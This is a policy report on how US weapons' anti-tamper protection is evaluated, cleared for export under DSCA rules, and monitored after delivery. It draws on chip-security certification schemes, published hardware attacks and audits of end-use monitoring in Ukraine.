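Even a good design can be built incorrectly. A worker might apply a coating too thinly or leave on a test connector that the engineers wanted disabled. Parts can also change unnoticed. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson warns that one make of memory chip may pass a test for leftover data while chips of the same make bought a year later fail, because the chipmaker has no reason to care about that property. A program that tested only early samples could end up with missiles whose keys partly survive erasure.

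It is harder to show that the protection will last long enough. If evaluators break in, they have found a weakness and know roughly how long it took them. If they fail, the test shows only that those evaluators didn't succeed with the tools and time they had.

Testers also have to show that the protection won't disable the weapon by mistake, which is difficult because false alarms should be rare. Suppose a program wants no more than 1 percent of its missiles to have a false alarm in a year. Testers would have to watch about 300 missiles for a year without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident of meeting that goal. Few programs could spare that many missiles. Testers can instead shake, heat and freeze a smaller number in a laboratory, but they have to assume that a few weeks of this adequately simulates years of storage and transport.

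### The Pentagon's procedure

The anti-tamper plan includes an evaluation plan, so a program should decide how to test its protection while engineers are still designing it. The Department of Defense's *Program Protection Plan Evaluation Criteria* (2014) calls for an anti-tamper concept at the first major approval point, an initial plan before the preliminary design review, and a final plan before the critical design review. If a program gives no evidence that it has submitted a plan, reviewers are supposed to withhold agreement. This rule is easy to enforce, but submitting a plan doesn't show that the protection is strong.

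*Testing for Anti-Tamper*, a page last updated in 2021 on AcqNotes, a reference site for acquisition staff, describes how programs test this protection. The program manager writes a verification and validation plan, and the executive agent or a service's own anti-tamper agent approves it before the decision to begin production. The program office then runs the tests on real or representative components. The executive agent watches and confirms that the protection works as planned. The manager and the agent can also arrange for the agent's laboratories to examine some parts further. The results go to the milestone decision authority.

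Representative components are cheaper and available sooner than finished weapons, but they may lack the weakness an attacker would exploit. For example, a finished missile may have a maintenance connector that runs from a circuit board to the outside. Evaluators who test only the board on a bench could miss that connector, even if it is the easiest way in.

AcqNotes appears to summarize older guidance. The 2015 directive requires the services and agencies to conduct "program-independent evaluations", following guidelines from the Secretary of the Air Force. A program's own engineers are poorly placed to evaluate their protection because they tend to test for the attacks they anticipated when designing it, and their manager wants the weapon to pass on time. The two accounts are compatible if the program office tests its own work before outsiders do, but it is unclear from the public documents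 whether programs usually do both.

Independence also depends on having enough experts. The U.S. Air Force's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2006) counted about eight recognized anti-tamper experts in the Department of Defense and estimated that validation work would require about 40 by fiscal year 2007. With only eight, the specialist who advised a program on its design could easily be the best person available to evaluate it. No public source gives the current number, although the agent's budget has since grown many times over.

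In 2009 the department still had no settled approach. A department briefing that year included the verification and validation strategy for critical program information as an open question. It tentatively suggested several kinds of test, including attack scenarios during operational testing, and described the department's testing resources as "still fragmented".

### Who pays for the tests

According to AcqNotes, the program manager pays for verification and validation (V&V), but the executive agent manages the resources for independent evaluations. The U.S. Air Force budget request for fiscal year 2014 listed financial support for evaluations among the agent's tasks. The two probably share the cost, with the program supplying the hardware and paying for its own tests while the agent provides some laboratories and specialists. In the 2006 document, the agent planned to spend only about $3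 million a year on V&V, while one program in GAO's 2004 review expected its testing to cost roughly $43 million.

Who pays for the test matters because funding determines how long the evaluators can keep attacking. A manager who is short of funds can buy a four-week test instead of a six-month one, and the shorter test is also less likely to find an expensive problem. Even an honest manager may do this, since every extra week of testing uses money the weapon needs elsewhere. If the agent pays, it has less reason to stop early, but it has to divide a fixed budget among many weapons. In either case, a report that the evaluators failed to get in means little unless it includes how many weeks they tried.

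### Why delay is hard to measure

The time an attack takes depends first on who is attacking. In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organizations, and designed its security modules with one group or another in mind. Anderson considers the classification dated, because clever outsiders can now rent equipment that once only the best-funded organizations had. If a program rated its protection against a university laboratory in 2010, a much less capable attacker might be able to do the same work today.

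Evaluators also need enough samples, because an attempt often destroys the device. In the earlier example, an attacker gets past a missile's sensors in one attempt out of five. A team with ten missiles would fail every time in about 11 percent of such tests (0.8<sup>10</sup>), and the program might conclude that its sensors were excellent. The team would need 14 straight failures to be 95 percent confident that the true success rate was below one in five. A foreign buyer with 200 missiles can lose far more of them to failed attempts than the evaluators can.

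Evaluators can't spend three years proving that a missile will resist reverse engineering for that long. They can save time by working with the design documents, or with samples on which the maker has switched off some of the defenses. They then estimate how much longer an adversary would need without that help. The estimate depends on their assumptions, and it will be too high if a spy has already stolen the documents.

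Two public schemes for testing commercial security products handle these difficulties in different ways. Neither was designed for weapons, and the executive agent's scale is not public.

### A checklist for cryptographic modules

The United States and Canada jointly certify cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys, under the FIPS 140-3 standard. The maker chooses one of four security levels and writes a policy describing how the module protects its secrets. A level 2 module, for example, should show signs if someone has tampered with it, while a level 4 module has to detect an intrusion from any direction and erase its keys.

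The maker then takes the module to an independent, government-accredited laboratory. According to *Test Evidence Workstream*, from the US standards agency NIST, the testers review the maker's documents, inspect the source code and run the module to see whether it behaves as described. They also do physical tests, such as trying to remove a tamper-evident sticker without leaving a trace. The laboratory sends its results to the joint US-Canadian program, whose staff raise any questions before issuing a certificate. NIST lists every certified module in a public database.

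With fixed requirements, two laboratories should reach much the same answer. But a buyer can't tell from a certificate how long a module would hold out against a skilled attacker, and the levels are unevenly spaced. IBM's engineers proposed six levels, and according to Anderson the government adopted the first three and the sixth. Experts often found modules certified at level 3 easy to attack under the earlier versions of the standard, while level 4 was so demanding that many of the better manufacturers aimed for something in between.

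Critics also complained that the older versions left out attacks through a module's software and commands. The IBM 4758 was the first commercial product certified at the highest level, yet Anderson and a colleague got it to reveal PINs and keys using only permitted commands. A bank that relied on the certificate could still have lost its secrets, even though the certificate was accurate about the hardware.

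### Scoring the effort of an attack

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for judging product security, evaluators look for the easiest successful attack they can find and score the effort it takes. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes the rules for chips in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a set of slides from the industry standards body GlobalPlatform, describes the same method of rating attacks.

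A licensed laboratory first looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. For a new chip, the attacks should take about three person-months. The evaluators write out their best attack as a set of instructions and score it twice. The first score covers the work of developing the attack, and the second covers the work a different attacker would need to repeat it on another chip using the instructions. The two scores together give the chip's rating. The maker can dispute the scores, and if the parties can't agree, the certification body decides.

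Suppose the hypothetical missile from earlier sections has a chip that stores the key to its seeker algorithm, and evaluators find one way to extract the key. The table applies ENISA's points to their hypothetical results.

| Factor | Invented result | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three months, then five days | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | An expert both times | 5 | 4 |
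| Knowledge of the design | Public information only | 0 | 0 |
| Chips used | 20, then 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | A tool costing over €200,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Chips with defenses switched off | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | 14 |

The chip scores 30 points. A score of 25 to 30 means that a chip resists attackers of "moderate" potential, and the top rating, "high", requires 31. If the evaluators had used 40 chips instead of 20 to develop the attack, the chip would have scored 31. If the price of the tool fell below €200,000, the same chip would score 26.

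The method scores skill, equipment, samples and knowledge separately, so a reader can see why a chip got its rating and dispute any part of it. When evaluators use chips whose defenses the maker has switched off, they score the attack twice, once with those chips, adding points for how hard they are to obtain, and once as an outsider would have to do it without them. They normally use the lower total.

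For weapons, though, the scale is too coarse for attacks that take months or years, which matter most. Increasing the attack's development time from three months to two years would add only one point, and only if the evaluators could support the longer estimate with measurements. ENISA suggests treating an attack as impractical if it takes about three to five years, because card issuers usually replace a generation of cards in that time, but missiles stay in service much longer. The score also can't be used to determine whether a weapon's protection will last 18 months or 36.

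ENISA gives no points for repeating an attack if the first success reveals a master key that all the devices share. If every missile used the same key, the chip would score only 16, the minimum for the lowest rating, "basic". (ENISA also expects an attack that needs such an expensive tool to rate at least "moderate", so the certification body would have to resolve the conflict.) A secret algorithm is much like a shared key, so the 16 points are a better guide than the 30 when the concern is countermeasures. The 30 points are more relevant when a buyer wants to alter every missile in the depot.

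The rules on samples also assume that nobody can collect a large share of the devices. Under ENISA's formula, an attack that needs 100 samples from a production run of 1,000 counts as impractical to develop. That is reasonable for bank cards held by 1,000 different people, but one foreign government might own 200 missiles from a run of 1,000.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) covers larger units with tamper-sensing enclosures, which are closer to a missile's electronics. It adds points if the attacker risks detection. Needing a week or more of access to a guarded unit can add nine points toward the 35 required for the top rating, but the same attack gets none of these points if the attacker can work undisturbed, as a buyer can in its own depot. American guards would therefore raise a unit's score without any change to its design, but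 only while they remained.

### What laboratories have found in chips sold as secure

*Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip* (2012) reports the best-known public result on a chip with military customers. Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs (not the Pentagon official of the same surname) examined the ProASIC3, a programmable chip that its maker promoted as highly secure. They reported finding an undocumented way to access the chip and extracting the key that protected it. They wrote that someone with the key could switch off the chip's security, read the customer's design and reprogram the chip.

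The maker, Microsemi, denied designing in any feature for bypassing a customer's security, and said the researchers had not given it enough technical detail to confirm or deny their findings. It described the access as a factory test facility. It said this facility was disabled in all the chips it shipped, and that nobody could enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. Customers could also choose a setting that blocked all passcodes.

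The two sides disagreed most about the word "backdoor", which implies that someone meant to let intruders in. Intent matters less for anti-tamper, because leftover test circuits are a familiar weakness in chips and an adversary can use one whatever its designer intended. The more important disagreement, which the public exchange did not settle, is whether the chip's normal settings would have stopped the researchers. The finding also does not show that anyone has extracted a secret from a weapon, since a weapon might use the stricter setting or have other layers of protection around the chip.

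Later work has found more weaknesses in security products. According to Anderson, Skorobogatov exposed the working chip inside a Vasco Digipass 270, a small battery-powered security device, in 2018 without cutting off its power, even though protective wires and epoxy surrounded it. In 2019 Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in a Gemalto security module that let them install their own software permanently and copy out all the module's secrets. They found the flaw in a software imitation of the module that came with the developer's kit, then confirmed it on a real one. An adversary could similarly use a weapon's simulators and test equipment to look for flaws before attacking the weapon itself.

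A 2024 result is more troubling for anyone who relies on certificates. Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab reported in *EUCLEAK* that, with physical access, he could recover secret keys from Infineon security chips, including those in a popular login device. The weakness was in Infineon's cryptographic software and, by his count, had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level. The evaluators were specialists looking for this general kind of problem. Repeated evaluations evidently add little assurance if each team makes the same assumptions.

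These cases show that a product can pass its official tests and still have a serious flaw for years. They don't show how often secure chips fail, because researchers rarely write papers about chips they couldn't break. Anderson's failure to break the IBM 4758's hardware is an exception, and he considers the best modules in banking and government able to withstand every known type of physical attack.

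### What outsiders can still check

No test results for the anti-tamper protection in any named weapon are public. According to Horgan, even the general material on assessments is on a website that requires a Department of Defense access card. Secrecy about the results is understandable, because an adversary who learned that evaluators had broken into a missile in five weeks would know that it was worth trying.

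A foreign buyer can test whether a missile works, but can't test its protection without trying to reverse engineer the missile, which the protection was built to prevent. The buyer can ask how often the tamper sensors give false alarms, how long it takes to restore a missile that has erased its keys, and who can do it. If the seller identifies a commercial cryptographic module in the weapon, the buyer can look it up in NIST's database and see which security level it reached. The certificate would cover only the module, not how the missile uses it.

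Legislators can ask for totals that reveal nothing about any one design, such as how many weapons had an independent evaluation last year, how many failed the first time, and how many the department exported before the evaluators had finished. They can also compare the number of qualified evaluators with the number of weapons awaiting evaluation, as the Air Force did in 2006. If the answers are classified, members with access can hear them in a closed session. Congress can also send auditors, as it did for GAO's two reviews.

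Auditors with security clearances could go further than GAO did and examine whether the protection is sufficient, without breaking into anything themselves. They could check who chose the evaluators, how many weeks and samples the evaluators had, and how the program extrapolated from weeks of testing to an estimate in years. They could also compare the tested hardware with what the factory now produces. If the program has switched to a different memory chip, the old result may no longer apply.

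## Clearing a weapon for export

The executive agent must approve the anti-tamper plan for any weapon containing critical program information (CPI) before the United States offers the weapon to a foreign government, and must accept the weapon's test results before it leaves the country. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages foreign military sales for the Pentagon, sets the timetable in its Security Assistance Management Manual. The main rules are in section C3.6 of the manual's third chapter, *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*.

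### A sale from request to delivery

If an ally asks to buy the hypothetical missile with the secret seeker algorithm, the Navy, which developed the missile, runs the sale as the "implementing agency". It must confirm with the executive agent that the missile has an approved anti-tamper plan. A missile already in American service may have one, since the agent normally approves a program's final plan before the critical design review. Otherwise, the program office must send the agent a plan at least 60 days before the Navy intends to make an offer.

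The offer is a letter of offer and acceptance (LOA), which becomes the contract when the buyer signs it. The Navy may not make the offer until the agent has approved the plan in writing, but an initial plan is enough, so engineers may still be designing the protection. The Navy must include any cost of maintaining the protection in the offer and certify to DSCA that it has met the anti-tamper requirements.

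Evaluators must finish testing the protection at least 60 days before the hardware leaves the United States. The missiles then have to wait for the agent's final written concurrence that the tests were satisfactory. If the Navy plans to make the offer on 1 June 2027 and ship the first missiles on 1 September 2030, it has to meet these dates:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Program office sends the plan to the agent | By 2 April 2027 |
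| Agent approves the plan in writing | Before the offer |
| Navy makes the offer | 1 June 2027 |
| Evaluators finish testing | By 3 July 2030 |
| Agent gives final written concurrence | Before the missiles leave |
| First missiles leave the United States | 1 September 2030 |

Section C3.6 sets no deadline for the agent to reply. If the agent returned the plan with objections in late May 2027, the Navy would have to postpone its offer. The second 60-day period probably gives the agent enough time to study a test report, but not enough for engineers to fix a serious flaw. If evaluators discovered in July 2030 that they could read the missile's key through a maintenance connector, the program might have to redesign a circuit board and test it again, so a cautious manager would finish testing many months earlier.

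The buyer bears much of the risk of delay. A 2012 version of the *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* commits the United States only to its best efforts to deliver on time and at the quoted price. The buyer agrees to pay the full cost even if it exceeds the estimate. A government that signed in 2027 could therefore have to pay in 2030 to redesign anti-tamper protection, even though it is not allowed to know the details of that protection.

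### The check before Congress is notified

The US government must notify Congress of large arms sales before offering them, and Congress can block a sale with a joint resolution, overriding a presidential veto if necessary. DSCA's *Incorporation of Guidance on Releasability Requirements Prior to Arms Export Control Act* (June 2026) added a table of the approvals an implementing agency needs before it submits its notification package to DSCA, including the executive agent's written approval of the anti-tamper plan. If the agency finds no critical program information in the weapon, it must document that finding.

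For a large sale, this check can come well before the deadline in section C3.6. To submit its package on 1 March 2027, the Navy would need the agent's approval by then. Section C3.6 alone wouldn't require the Navy to send the plan until a month later. If the agent took 60 days to review the plan, the program office would have to send it by 31 December 2026.

DSCA describes the table as a consolidation of existing rules, but the manual previously instructed agencies to process technology approvals at the same time as the notification. Congress could therefore have been considering a sale while the agent was still reviewing the anti-tamper plan. The new sequence should prevent that. But legislators still consider the sale before testing is complete, possibly years before, so they cannot know whether the finished protection will work.

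Anti-tamper is one of thirteen review processes for releasing technology, according to DSCU's *Technology Transfer, Disclosure, Export Controls, and International Programs Security*, a textbook from the Pentagon's school for arms-sales staff. Officials call these processes "pipes". Before the Pentagon mapped them, officials had trouble telling whether a sale had every approval it needed.

### The separate route for stealth technology

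Stealth technology and technology for detecting stealth aircraft need a further review. The Tri-Service Committee, the committee of the three military departments that confirms horizontal protection, can issue a decision memorandum with anti-tamper conditions. If a sale needs this memorandum, the implementing agency must obtain it before submitting the notification package and meet all its conditions before making an offer.

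An ordinary weapon needs only an approved plan before the offer. The committee can apparently demand more at that stage, perhaps that engineers remove a component from the export version. The manual with the detailed rules is not public, so outsiders can't see what conditions the committee usually sets.

DSCA says anti-tamper requirements are "typically addressed" through these memorandums, which is surprising because most weapons are not stealthy. This may be because many modern radars and missile seekers could help detect stealth aircraft, which would bring them under the committee's review. If so, the committee may have more influence over exports than its narrow title suggests.

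### What buyers learn from the contract

In October 2000 the military services wanted exact wording on anti-tamper for their contracts. DSCA's *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Note Regarding Anti-Tamper (AT) Measures* (2000) supplied a two-sentence note for every offer that included equipment. The later version states that the United States may put anti-tamper protection into weapons containing critical program information, and that the protection will not affect operations, maintenance or logistics if the buyer follows the technical manuals.

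A buyer can't tell from the note whether its weapon has any protection, because the same wording goes to a government buying trucks and one buying missiles. The note leaves out which components the protection covers, what would trigger it and whether it would erase a key or destroy a chip.

If one of the buyer's technicians opens a sealed case against the manual's instructions and the missile erases its key, the United States has not broken its promise. A false alarm is different, because the buyer may have followed every instruction and still have a missile that doesn't work. Even then, the 2012 standard terms give the buyer limited help. The United States gives no general warranty on the weapons it sells, though it will try to get one from the manufacturer if the buyer asks in time and pays for it.

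Pentagon guidelines from May 2000, which DSCA sent to the services with its *Statement of Anti-Tamper (AT) Measures in the Letter of Offer and Acceptance* (2000), required contracts to state any limits that anti-tamper measures placed on maintenance and logistics. Manuals had to state that the weapon contained protection, specify which repairs the user could do, and warn that unauthorized work might cause damage. If unauthorized maintenance triggered the protection, the United States would regard it as a hostile attempt at reverse engineering, and the buyer would lose its warranty.

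The guidelines normally left the presence of anti-tamper protection unclassified, so a buyer could reasonably ask before signing whether the weapon has it and which repairs only Americans may do. For a military planning for war, the answers matter more than the note's general assurance.

### From the 2005 memorandum to the 2026 rules

DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, a memorandum of 30 August 2005, added an anti-tamper section to the manual. It required implementing agencies to coordinate with the executive agent before proposing to transfer equipment containing critical program information (CPI), and to certify compliance when they sent an offer to DSCA for processing. It set no deadlines and did not explicitly require the agent's written approval or completed tests. It also narrowed the contract note from weapons in general to those containing CPI.

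In 2010, DSCA revised the manual to require the agent to review electronic warfare systems, such as radar jammers, before export. DSCA's *Update of Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions* moved the anti-tamper note into the standard terms, effective 1 January 2011. Agencies no longer had to add the note to each new offer, but buyers could probably overlook it more easily among the terms on payment and shipping.

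The 2005 memorandum, which required only consultation and a certificate, lapsed when the agency rewrote the whole manual in 2012. Under the current section C3.6, the agent can block both the offer and the export.

### Commercial sales and surplus weapons

The US government issues no letter of offer in a direct commercial sale, so the deadline to submit a plan 60 days before the offer doesn't apply. The weapon must still meet the anti-tamper directive's requirements before export. The manufacturer must get an export license from the State Department, and a Pentagon office, the Defense Technology Security Administration, reviews the application.

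The Pentagon can't authorize the export, according to DSCU. It can presumably object to the license or ask the State Department to make anti-tamper protection a condition. But the manual gives no anti-tamper timetable for commercial licenses, and a company that didn't ask about protection early may already have promised its customer a delivery date. Some purchases need both kinds of authorization because the US government sells part of the package and a company sells the rest.

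The Department of Defense's directive also covers surplus weapons, and section C3.6 applies to them if the government offers them through an LOA. Their age can make compliance difficult. The May 2000 guidelines exempted weapons already in service, so a surplus weapon that was in service then may contain critical program information but have no anti-tamper protection.

The service that owns such a weapon can pay to modify it, remove the sensitive component, or cancel the transfer. It can also conclude that the technology is now too old to count as critical. That conclusion may well be correct, but someone outside the service should check it because it is also the cheapest option.

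### Where the process can fail

The prohibitions in section C3.6 do not stop a weapon from being exported if the implementing agency wrongly decides that it contains no critical program information (CPI). The 2026 table requires the agency to document this decision but doesn't explicitly require the executive agent to approve it. The agency is often part of the same service that developed the weapon and wants to sell it.

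The guidelines of May 2000 recommended an assessment by a disinterested party, such as a government laboratory. A program could use its main contractor only if no qualified outsider was available. Requiring an outside assessment whenever an agency reports no critical program information (CPI) would make it less likely that CPI is missed. Auditors can examine the written record, but they may not see it until after the weapon has been exported.

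Pressure for speed can encourage the same mistake. DSCA's *Revised Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Document Processing Performance Metric* describes a target, set in 2001, for 80 percent of offers to reach the buyer within 120 days of the request. If a program without an approved plan had to meet that target today, the 60-day rule would leave it only 60 days to write one. It could save time by submitting a thin plan or deciding that it didn't need one.

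The Department of Defense (2012) later set out to simplify its technology reviews and finish them on time. Under a law for fiscal year 2024, the services and the offices that run the reviews must now supply monthly figures, which the Pentagon uses partly to encourage faster reviews. Review times can show which reviewers are slow, but not which ones approved weak protection.

Starting the technology reviews earlier is a safer way to save time. When US military staff in a foreign country expect a request, they can ask for the reviews to begin before it arrives, with the support of the regional military command. They have to describe how the buyer would guard and repair the equipment, and whether the buyer trades arms with potential adversaries of the United States. Having this information early could help engineers plan for a buyer that wants to do its own repairs.

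Problems are harder to avoid when the United States sells a weapon whose design is unfinished, because an anti-tamper plan that looks sound on paper may fail in the finished weapon. DSCA still allows agencies to offer certain electronic warfare systems during development if the systems have "a path to certification" by the National Security Agency, and the buyer's contract may include money for certification. Waiting for a finished design would delay deliveries to allies and might drive them to another supplier.

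By the time evaluators find the problem, the buyer may have paid for much of the order and the factory may have built dozens of missiles. Under the 2012 terms, the United States can cancel or suspend a sale before delivery only in "unusual and compelling circumstances" when the national interest requires it, and must then cover its suppliers' termination costs. Refusing concurrence in 2030 would be much more expensive than rejecting the plan in 2027, and officials would be under pressure to accept a doubtful test result. Section C3.6 has no procedure for shipping a weapon that has failed its tests, but outsiders don't know whether the Pentagon has ever made an exception.

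US officials are supposed to avoid giving buyers a false impression that classified technology will be available. According to DSCA, they must tell buyers that the United States is not committed to supplying it until the responsible officials approve its disclosure. But a weapon's CPI may be unclassified, and the standard anti-tamper note does not warn the buyer that delivery depends on passing the tests. Adding that warning to the contract would let the buyer plan for a delay and make it easier for the agent to refuse concurrence if the protection failed.

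## Keeping protection working after delivery

The executive agent's final approval covers a missile as it leaves the United States. The buyer may then keep it for thirty years, while batteries run down, technicians replace parts and attackers get better tools. The buyer owns the missile, but the US government can still influence what happens because it often supplies the spare parts and software and sends people to count the most sensitive weapons.

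### Thirty years in a depot

The Department of Defense's directive requires a weapon's anti-tamper plan to cover protection throughout the weapon's life, including the management of any keys. The offer to the buyer must include the cost of maintaining that protection. No such plan is public, so the points below about batteries, spares and upgrades are inferred from how commercial devices work and applied to the hypothetical missile with the secret seeker algorithm.

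Suppose the missile's tamper sensors run on a battery that lasts ten years. Each missile needs two replacement batteries over thirty years, so a buyer with 200 missiles needs 400 batteries. If technicians set off the tamper response by mistake in 1 percent of replacements, four missiles lose their keys.

If nobody replaces the batteries, the result depends on where the key is stored. A key in battery-powered memory disappears and the missile stops working, which the buyer will notice sooner or later. If the key is in permanent memory and the battery powers only the sensors, the missile can no longer detect tampering but still works, so the buyer has little reason to report the dead battery.

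A missile's spare parts can contain the same secrets as the missile. A spare guidance unit may carry a full copy of the seeker algorithm and may sit in a warehouse long after the buyer has fired its last missile. Spares can also run short. DSCA allows the sale of detailed technical drawings for maintenance only if there is no other viable way to do it. This limits foreign access to design information, but a buyer who can no longer get a protected circuit board has an innocent reason to reverse engineer one.

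An upgrade can add more valuable secrets to a weapon without strengthening its protection. If the Navy loads a much better seeker algorithm into a twenty-year-old missile, the original coating and sensors may be too weak to protect it. The Navy can also install new keys during an upgrade, but these protect only what the missile stores afterwards. An adversary who copied the encrypted software in year 5 can keep trying to decrypt that copy even if the Navy changes the key in year 10.

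A buyer that wants to resell the missiles needs the State Department's written consent, and the new owner must promise to protect them. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, the manual's chapter on checking weapons after delivery, requires the seller to fill in a questionnaire. The form covers encryption equipment and the databases in electronic warfare systems, but it has no question about whether the anti-tamper protection still works. If a hostile government takes power in a revolution, it gets the missiles without anyone filling in the questionnaire.

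At the end of a weapon's life, the buyer often moves it from a military unit to a holding area. DSCA warns that staff there may not know about the weapon's classified features. American officials must watch the destruction of the most closely monitored weapons, but they can rely on the buyer's paperwork for others.

### How encryption keys age

Keys get easier to guess as computers get faster. The code-breaking times that Huber and Scott printed in 1999 can be used to estimate how much easier. If attackers' computers double in speed every two years, they double 15 times in thirty years, and an attacker can by then try 2<sup>15</sup>, or about 33,000, times as many keys per second as at the start.

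| Key length | Time to find the key, as printed in 1999 | Time 30 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 35 hours | 4 seconds |
| 64 bits | 1 year | 16 minutes |
| 80 bits | 70,000 years | 2 years |
| 112 bits | 10<sup>14</sup> years | 3 billion years |
| 128 bits | 10<sup>19</sup> years | 300 trillion years |

An engineer in 1999 could reasonably have thought that an 80-bit key would stay secure for longer than any missile stayed in service. On these assumptions, one computer in 2029 would find the key in about two years, and a hundred could do it in about eight days.

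Longer keys stay secure because each extra bit offsets one doubling in computer speed. If speeds double every two years, a 128-bit key will be as hard to guess after thirty years as a 113-bit key was at the start. Even if speeds doubled every year, guessing a 128-bit key after thirty years would take one computer about nine billion years, or a million computers about nine thousand years. A large quantum computer could in theory search much faster, which is one reason cautious designers use 256-bit keys.

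The doubling rate is an assumption, but no plausible rate makes guessing a 128-bit key practical with ordinary computers. However, an attacker who has the missile can try to read the key from its memory chip, and a 128-bit key is hardly more difficult to read than a 64-bit one. Anderson's estimates for smartcards suggest that the price of this kind of attack fell steeply between 2007 and 2019, while the chip in a stored missile stays the same.

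The encryption algorithm may be fixed too, because engineers sometimes build it into a chip's circuits to make it run faster. If mathematicians later find a flaw in the algorithm, a longer key may not help, and the owner may have to open every missile and replace the chip.

### When a whole method becomes obsolete

A large quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography in common use, which pairs a secret key with a public one. In August 2024 NIST published standards for replacements and encouraged computer administrators to start switching as soon as possible.

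The main replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in it than in the older methods, so a missile's designers can't assume that the replacements will last thirty years either.

Outsiders can't tell which cryptographic methods exported weapons use, so they can only infer how quantum computers would affect those weapons. A missile could use public-key cryptography to check that a software update came from the manufacturer, which would sign the update with its secret key. Someone who could forge that signature with a quantum computer might load altered software without opening the case. The missile's stored software is probably encrypted with a single secret key, a method that quantum computers threaten much less.

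A missile exported in 2027 may still be in service in 2057, so its designers should let it accept a new digital signature method. Otherwise, it could be stuck with a broken one for decades. However, an attacker can also try to abuse the update mechanism.

### Faster reverse engineering with AI

An adversary who has an unencrypted copy of a missile's software still has to understand it. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine code for the processor. The missile contains only the machine code. Turning that back into something people can read used to take experts a long time, which gave the weapon some protection even after its encryption had failed.

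Hobbyists do similar work on old video games, and rebuilding one game's source code can take a team of volunteers years. AI agents can speed this up because they can compile their rebuilt code and automatically check the result against the original.

There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a weapon, but the methods probably work on more than games. Weapon software may run on unusual processors, and an adversary may not have the compiler that produced it, which would make automatic checking harder. But an adversary doesn't need to rebuild all of a missile's source code to jam it. Understanding how the seeker rejects decoys may be enough.

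The hypothetical missile's layers held for 36 months, 18 of which were spent recovering its software. Suppose ten of those 18 months went to understanding the machine code. If AI cut the ten months to one, the total would fall to 27 months. The coating and the sensor enclosure would take as long to defeat as before, so hardware protection would account for a larger share of the delay. Obfuscation, which makes code hard for a person to follow, would probably lose the most value.

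The designers of missiles delivered ten years ago chose the protection with human analysts in mind. If an adversary already has a copy of the software, the Pentagon can't make that copy take months longer to analyze.

### What inspectors count and see

The Pentagon checks on weapons after delivery through Golden Sentry, a DSCA program that covers transfers between governments. Every weapon gets at least routine monitoring, in which US military staff in the buyer's country look out for misuse during their other work and record what they see at least once a quarter.

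More sensitive weapons get enhanced monitoring. Before delivery, a US military service must certify that the storage site is secure. American staff check the weapons by serial number within 90 days of delivery, then count all of them by sight at least once a year and inspect the storage sites. If a weapon is away for repair or on deployment, they must count it within 90 days of its return.

In May 2026 DSCA issued clearer criteria for choosing these weapons. Its *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) tells the services to consider what the United States would lose if an adversary got a weapon's critical program information (CPI) or built-in encryption equipment, and whether terrorists could easily hide and use the weapon. A general, admiral or senior civilian must sign the recommendation, and the services must review every designation each year.

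A weapon that contains CPI is therefore a candidate for enhanced monitoring, but may not receive it. The list of designated weapons is not public. A weapon with anti-tamper protection could still get only routine monitoring, which does not require anyone from the United States to count it.

A yearly count is good at revealing a missing missile but much worse at revealing that someone has studied one, since an engineer could X-ray a missile and return it to its rack with the right serial number. The published rules contain no instruction for inspectors to open the case or check the tamper sensors, but the unpublished checklists for particular weapons may.

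Inspectors can put seals on a weapon's container if the buyer agrees. A broken seal shows that someone opened the container, and an intact one saves inspectors work at the next count. But the buyer's technicians may have to open containers for maintenance, so a broken seal doesn't necessarily mean wrongdoing.

DSCA also sends teams from headquarters to assess how well the buyer and the local American staff follow the rules. The buyer learns of these visits months ahead because the teams need access to military sites. Such notice is unavoidable in a friendly country, but it gives a dishonest buyer time to reassemble a missile it has taken apart. DSCA can order a more urgent assessment if intelligence or another source suggests a violation.

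### What the audits found

DSCA acknowledged in a policy memorandum on war zones that it had designed its monitoring for peacetime, when Americans can visit depots. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the US embassy in Kyiv closed, and American staff could not resume even limited counts inside Ukraine until October 2022. That December, DSCA changed its rules so that a country at war could count its own weapons, for example with barcode scanners, and send in the results.

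Ukraine's weapons under enhanced monitoring included AMRAAM air-to-air missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles and, later, AIM-9X Sidewinders. By June 2023, 59 percent of the monitored equipment in the country by value ($1.005 billion of $1.699 billion) was overdue for a count, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024).

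The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that monitoring had improved greatly. By May 2024 the value of monitored equipment had risen to $2.61 billion, but the overdue share had dropped to 12 percent, worth about $200 million. Quarterly reports from the Ukrainian armed forces accounted for much of the progress.

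Some of the improvement came from American staff taking missiles off the overdue list once Ukraine reported them fired, lost or destroyed. The inspector general thought Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of the missiles that nobody had ever counted. That is plausible for Javelins and Stingers in 2022, but nobody can now check what happened to each one.

Reports from the buyer can also be wrong. Ukraine listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or expended, then later found them on hand. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with them, and mistakes are understandable in a war. But a dishonest buyer could take a missile apart and report it as fired in training, and a count of the remaining missiles would not reveal the false report.

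Resale and donation created a larger gap in the records. The Pentagon's database had no inventory data for 30 percent of the monitored weapons that other countries had passed on to Ukraine. The State Department approved these transfers but often didn't tell the American offices responsible for counting the weapons. If one of these weapons turned up in a Russian laboratory, the Pentagon might have trouble tracing it.

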